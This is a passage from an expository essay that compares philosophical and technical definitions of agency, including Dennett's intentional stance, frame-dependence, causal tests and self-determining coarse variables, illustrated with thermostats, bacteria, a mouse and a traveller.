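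Landauer's principle concerns how much information an agent erases, which is separate from how complicated its rules are. Even a very short program can wipe an entire disk, while a long one can run without erasing anything. The limit is also extremely loose. Under Li's formula, one watt for one second allows a rule about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits long, which is ample for a world model that looks nothing like language or logic.

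## Whether agency belongs to the system or to its description

Physical limits make an agent's world model coarse. An observer who calls something an agent is also using a coarse description, and the two kinds of coarseness are easy to confuse. When the woman on her way to the station treats many arrangements of cars as "heavy traffic", the simplification is in her own world model. Someone could confirm this by rearranging the cars and seeing that she makes the same choice. When an observer says that she wants to catch the nine o'clock train, the simplification is in his description of her, which leaves out her neurons, her muscles and most of her movements.

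Whether people describe a system as an agent doesn't always match whether it has a world model. People say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees, although it has no world model. An engineer may model a crowd leaving a stadium as a fluid, without mentioning anyone's aims, although everybody in the crowd has a world model. These cases raise the question of whether being an agent is a fact about a system or only a convenient way to describe it.

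### Dennett's intentional stance

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of predicting what a system will do. An observer can take the physical stance and rely on the system's physical properties, or take the design stance and rely on how its designer meant it to work. An observer who takes the intentional stance attributes beliefs and desires to the system and expects it to do what would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true.

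An observer who takes the physical stance would need the state of every neuron to predict what a woman will do in the morning. If he takes the intentional stance, he needs to know only that she wants to catch a train and believes it leaves at nine. He can then predict that she will be on the platform by nine, however she gets there. The intentional stance gains him almost nothing with a thermostat, because "it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer" lets him predict no more than "it switches the heating on below 20 degrees".

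On this view, an agent is a system whose behaviour people can usefully understand as the pursuit of a goal. What counts as useful depends partly on the observer, because different observers want to predict different things. But once they agree on what to predict and how accurately, it is a fact about the system whether describing it as pursuing a goal makes the prediction easier.

Laurent Orseau and others tried to give an exact definition of an agent, as a system whose behaviour an observer can compress by describing it in terms of an objective. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two problems with this definition. First, the behaviour of a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice takes only one bit to describe, and no statement of its goal is shorter than that. Second, the definition depends only on what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be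 the perfect size to block a pipe may count as an agent.

### The slime mould in four sciences

*A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) extends Dennett's idea to whole sciences. Terms such as "memory" and "strategic reasoning" compress behaviour, and researchers in each field use the ones that help them predict what they study. Hallgren's main example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism with no nervous system. In a maze, it sends tubes down every path, then withdraws all but those on the shortest route between food sources. If researchers cut that route, the mould finds the second-best one.

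A control theorist can model the density of material ρᵢ in each segment of tube by

$$\frac{d\rho_i}{dt}=\alpha(\rho_i^{*}-\rho_i)+\beta\sum_{j\in N(i)}(\rho_j-\rho_i)$$

The first term moves the segment toward a target density ρᵢ\*, and the second lets material flow between neighbouring segments. Nothing in the equation represents a memory or a map. A cognitive scientist would probably deny that the mould is an agent, because it has no working memory and does not represent a goal. A developmental biologist may treat each region of it as a small agent that senses food and coordinates with its neighbours. A computer scientist sees a search algorithm running on living material. Hallgren concludes that none of these descriptions is simply wrong, since each predicts something the others don't.

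The control theorist's equation explains less than Hallgren suggests. If all segments have the same target, they all end up with the same density, including those in dead ends. The model picks out the shortest route only if the modeller chooses targets that favour it.

The fields also disagree about how the mould will behave. The cognitive scientist's description implies that it will not transfer anything from one maze to another, while the biologist's suggests that it will respond flexibly to new disturbances. Experiments can settle both questions. If people agreed on all the results but still disagreed about whether to call the mould an agent, the choice would be a matter of convenience.

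### Four conditions and a frame of reference

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed that an agent must define its own individuality, be a source of activity in its environment, and regulate this activity by norms. They thought even protocells, simple chemical precursors of living cells, could qualify.

Abel and colleagues divide the last condition into having a goal (normativity) and adjusting behaviour to pursue it (adaptivity). They argue that checking any of the resulting four conditions first requires a choice that the system itself does not determine, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

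To check individuality, an observer has to draw a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, who may count it as part of herself or as part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it. A thermostat's boundary could enclose only the switch, or the heater as well. Nan Jiang showed that the boundary can affect which policy is best for a learning program.

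A system is the source of its action if it causes the action itself instead of being moved by something outside it. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. An observer needs a causal model to tell the two apart, and the verdict can depend on which variables the model includes. If it left out the crane operator, for instance, the wrecking ball might look like the source of its own swing.

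Goals are even harder to pin down, because behaviour alone cannot rule out trivial ones. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock rolls downhill as if it wanted to reach the bottom. Any behaviour is also consistent with a goal that gives every outcome a value of zero, since no action is then better than any other. An observer therefore needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones, such as preferring the simplest explanation or the most useful one.

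Calling a system adaptive requires choosing what counts as a change in behaviour. A thermostat is adaptive if any response to a change of input counts, but not if its rule for responding has to change, because it always responds to the same temperature in the same way.

Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame, though they acknowledge that they have neither a mathematical definition of frames nor a formal proof. Their argument shows that "is it an agent?" is an incomplete question, but not that the answer changes with the frame for every system. For the source of action, they claim only that two plausible choices give different verdicts in some cases, and their claim about adaptivity covers only "many" systems. A person might still count as an agent in every reasonable frame.

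A measurement can depend on a frame and still be objective. The speed of a train depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but physicists can convert one figure into the other. Nobody has a rule for converting between frames of agency, and Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

In their argument about individuality, they also replace a demanding condition with an easier one. Barandiaran and colleagues require a system to define its *own* boundary. A bacterium builds and repairs its membrane wherever an observer draws the boundary, but the person with the stick does nothing comparable to make the stick part of her.

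### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that learned its customers had become more sensitive to price would probably change its prices. A rock blocking a pipe would stay as it is if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent by this definition, even if it blocks water well.

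Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It heads left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. An experimenter can then change the ice or the position of the cheese:

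| Chance of going where it heads | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it heads right | Success if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 58% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that wants the cheese should switch to going left in the last two rows, provided it has had a chance to discover the change, for example over repeated trials. The second row is not a useful test because going right is still best.

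The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants. Suppose she makes the chance of getting cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that an algorithm based on such experiments correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system, but the proof assumes that every agent always does what is best for it. A mouse like Simon's chooser might be satisfied with a 30% chance of cheese and never switch, so the test would fail to identify it as an agent. The algorithm also mistakes two agents with exactly the same goal, such as a person and a robot that assists her, for a single agent.

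Abel and colleagues use this work as evidence for frame-dependence. Kenton and colleagues agree that the results depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the cheese, the algorithm identifies the mouse's position as its goal. They also describe a learning program in which one part predicts the reward for each action and another uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed model of this program contains two agents, while a coarser model contains one.

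*Discovering Agents* warns that the choice of coarse-graining may affect whether its algorithm finds any agents. In an online discussion of the paper, one co-author said he expected coarse-graining to change the number of agents but not whether there are any, though he had no results to support this. Another participant objected that the test requires someone to decide in advance what counts as a policy, and asked whether a spinal reflex would qualify.

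The author replied that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a "decision" by evolution. The paper treats thermostats the same way. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. This is a reasonable way to trace where purposes come from, but it makes the thermostat's agency largely a fact about its designers.

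### Coarse variables that a system forms for itself

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, want a definition of agency that does not depend on how an observer interprets a system. They point to Braitenberg vehicles, simple carts whose sensors connect directly to their motors. The goals these carts seem to pursue exist only in the observer's interpretation.

The proposal starts with internal coarse-graining, in which a system's own workings determine which differences matter to it. Suppose a protein in a cell has ten sites, each with or without a phosphate group, so that it has 1,024 possible forms. If the sites change independently and each reaction depends on only one of them, the average course of the reactions can be predicted from just ten numbers, the share of proteins with a phosphate at each site. A biologist discovers these ten variables rather than choosing them.

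The coarse variables then constrain the finer processes. Horibe and Suzuki call this downward causation, in a weak sense that adds no new forces and breaks no physical laws. For example, when the bacterium *E. coli* gets warmer, it suppresses its genes for respiration before oxygen runs out, because warmth has usually preceded a loss of oxygen. Temperature summarizes the motion of many molecules, and the cell's response to it changes which proteins the cell makes next.

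The detailed state *X* gives rise to a coarse state *V*, and the system's organization *F* carries it toward an anticipated next state *F*(*V*). Noise and outside events usually make the real next state differ somewhat from *F*(*V*). Horibe and Suzuki call this difference the internal gap and regard it as the signal that drives the system to correct itself. They say a person with an anxiety disorder, who keeps expecting threats that do not come, is still an agent because she has such a gap, even though she fails to correct it.

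On their account, a system is an agent if it has this loop and generates and maintains its own organization instead of receiving it from a designer. They apply this to the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed with spinning arms that swing outward and close the valve as the engine speeds up. They accept that the angle of the arms exerts downward causation on the valve, but deny that the governor compresses any information. That seems doubtful, since one angle corresponds to countless arrangements of steam molecules, just as one temperature does in the bacterium. A clearer difference is that an engineer gave the governor its purpose.

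The evidence that bacteria generate their own organization is also weaker than it looks. When researchers reversed the relation between temperature and oxygen, populations of *E. coli* evolved to weaken the link between their responses to the two. That shows a lineage adapting over generations, and a single bacterium inherits the result. Kenton and colleagues would say that the bacterium's agency comes partly from the process that created it, as a thermostat's does.

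### Can a coarse variable cause anything?

A coarse variable supervenes on finer ones, meaning that it cannot change unless they do. The standard worry about downward causation, which philosophers associate with Jaegwon Kim, is that if the finer variables already determine what happens next, the coarse one seems to be an epiphenomenon, a side effect with no influence of its own.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, state the worry as a lemma. Let *x* be the fine state and *X* = *b*(*x*) the coarse one. Leaving out some inputs, suppose that the next fine state depends on both:

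$$x_{t+1}=p(x_t,\,X_t)=p\bigl(x_t,\,b(x_t)\bigr)=p'(x_t)$$

The coarse variable isn't needed to predict a system's behaviour if the full microscopic state is known. A thermostat responds to temperature, for example, but anyone who knew the state of every molecule in the room and the thermostat could predict what the thermostat would do without mentioning temperature. The lemma applies equally to the coarse variables in Horibe and Suzuki's account.

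Ohmura and colleagues try to avoid it by giving the coarse level its own law. Their system contains several functions, each of which depends entirely on fine physical states, just as a neural network's function depends on its connection strengths. The system also stores a list of symbols that specifies an equation between the functions. Feedback adjusts the fine states until the equation holds.

Suppose the function *X* multiplies a number by *a* and *Y* adds *b*, with *a* = 3 and *b* = 2. The list specifies *XY* = *YX*, so the order of the two operations should make no difference. Applied to a number *d*, the two orders give *a*(*d* + *b*) and *ad* + *b*, which differ by *b*(*a* − 1) = 4. Feedback can lower *a* to 1, which removes the error, and the system comes to rest. Then the list changes to *YY* = *Y*, so adding *b* twice should have the same effect as adding it once. This change of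 equation creates a new error, *b* = 2, and the system starts moving again as feedback reduces *b* to zero.

Ohmura and colleagues equate the "I" that initiates an action with the law that changes the list. The list does not supervene on *a* and *b*, so it can change first and cause them to change later. Their account describes a mechanism someone could build, unlike the intentional stance, which they criticize for predicting behaviour without explaining what produces it.

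But the escape depends on what they count as the lower level. Any real system has to store the list physically, in neurons or memory chips. If the fine state includes this storage, it again determines what happens next, and the lemma applies to the whole system. Ohmura and colleagues accept that physical causes are enough to account for every physical event, and argue that Kim confused this with the claim that causes at one level are enough. So they are describing one part of a physical system setting targets for another. A thermostat with a timer has much the same structure, though they would not accept it as an agent because its targets are absolute temperatures instead of relations between the system's own functions. They also admit it is not fully clear how their system would determine meaningful goals.

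The worry that coarse variables have no causal power of their own matters less for prediction. Someone who wants to know whether the heating will come on is better off measuring the temperature than tracking the molecules, even if only the molecules cause anything. A coarse variable can therefore still be the right one for a planner's world model.

### A thermostat, a bacterium and a traveller

The definition in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on the causal test. It requires a system to act toward an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree and ranks humans highest, because they can imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently.

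The bacterium in the comparison is an *E. coli* following a rising concentration of sugar. It cannot steer. It swims straight for a while, then tumbles into a random new direction, and it tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. The traveller is the woman choosing between the bus and walking.

| Account | Thermostat | Bacterium | Traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | Adds little | Agent if talk of goals helps prediction | Agent |
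| Abel and colleagues | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Not an agent | Agent | Agent |
| Kenton and colleagues, system alone | Not an agent | Probably not an agent | Agent |
| Kenton and colleagues, with the process that created it | Agent | Probably an agent | Agent |
| Miehling and colleagues | Not an agent | Unclear | Agent |
| Horibe and Suzuki | Not an agent | Minimal agent | Agent in the fullest sense |
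| Ohmura and colleagues | Not an agent | Not an agent without a separate coarse-level law | Agent if her brain has such a law |

Some of these verdicts are inferences. For example, Horibe and Suzuki assess the Watt governor instead of a thermostat, and Kenton and colleagues do not discuss bacteria. If an experimenter replaced the sugar with a substance that affects the same receptors but has no food value, a single bacterium would presumably keep swimming toward it, because its rule responds to the receptors and not to whether it gets fed. Horibe and Suzuki point out that bacteria swim away from the same attractants when the concentration becomes harmful. This response is more complex, but one fixed rule could cover both cases.

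The accounts disagree most about the bacterium because they use different criteria. Barandiaran and colleagues, like Horibe and Suzuki, look for a system that maintains itself, as a bacterium does, whereas Kenton and colleagues look for one that revises its policy, which a single bacterium probably cannot do in the relevant way. A computer program that keeps learning can pass Kenton and colleagues' causal test, but Horibe and Suzuki exclude it because a designer chose its objective.

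Some biologists doubt that the question is worth asking. *Biological agency* (2024) argues that feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain this behaviour better, and that there is no evidence that talk of agency can advance experiments. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, replies in effect that we need concepts such as norms and reasons to account for purposive systems, from the protocell upward. Both sides can agree on everything the bacterium does. By Hallgren's standard, defenders of agency would have to show that calling the bacterium an agent leads to predictions that the feedback account does not make.

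### Does an agent have to plan?

Most of these accounts do not require planning. An observer can take the intentional stance toward a system that never compares two actions. Horibe and Suzuki require a system to anticipate its own next state, but not to predict the results of alternatives. Ohmura and colleagues require a law that switches its goals, which could work without any prediction. Miehling and colleagues come closest, because they require a representation of how actions lead to outcomes. (Bratman had likewise allowed that an animal can act purposively without being a planning agent.)

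The mouse can also pass the causal test without planning. If it has many trials after the cheese moves, it can repeat whichever choice has worked best lately. In a stricter version of the test, the mouse would get information about the change and be scored only on its next choice. The woman would pass this version, because if she hears on the radio that a bridge on the bus route has closed, she can decide to walk that same morning, even if the bridge has never closed before.

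One such success would not prove that she had planned, because she might already have had a rule for closed bridges. But as with the workshop robot's lookup table, the more new changes she handles correctly on the first attempt, the less plausible it is that she had a separate rule for each.
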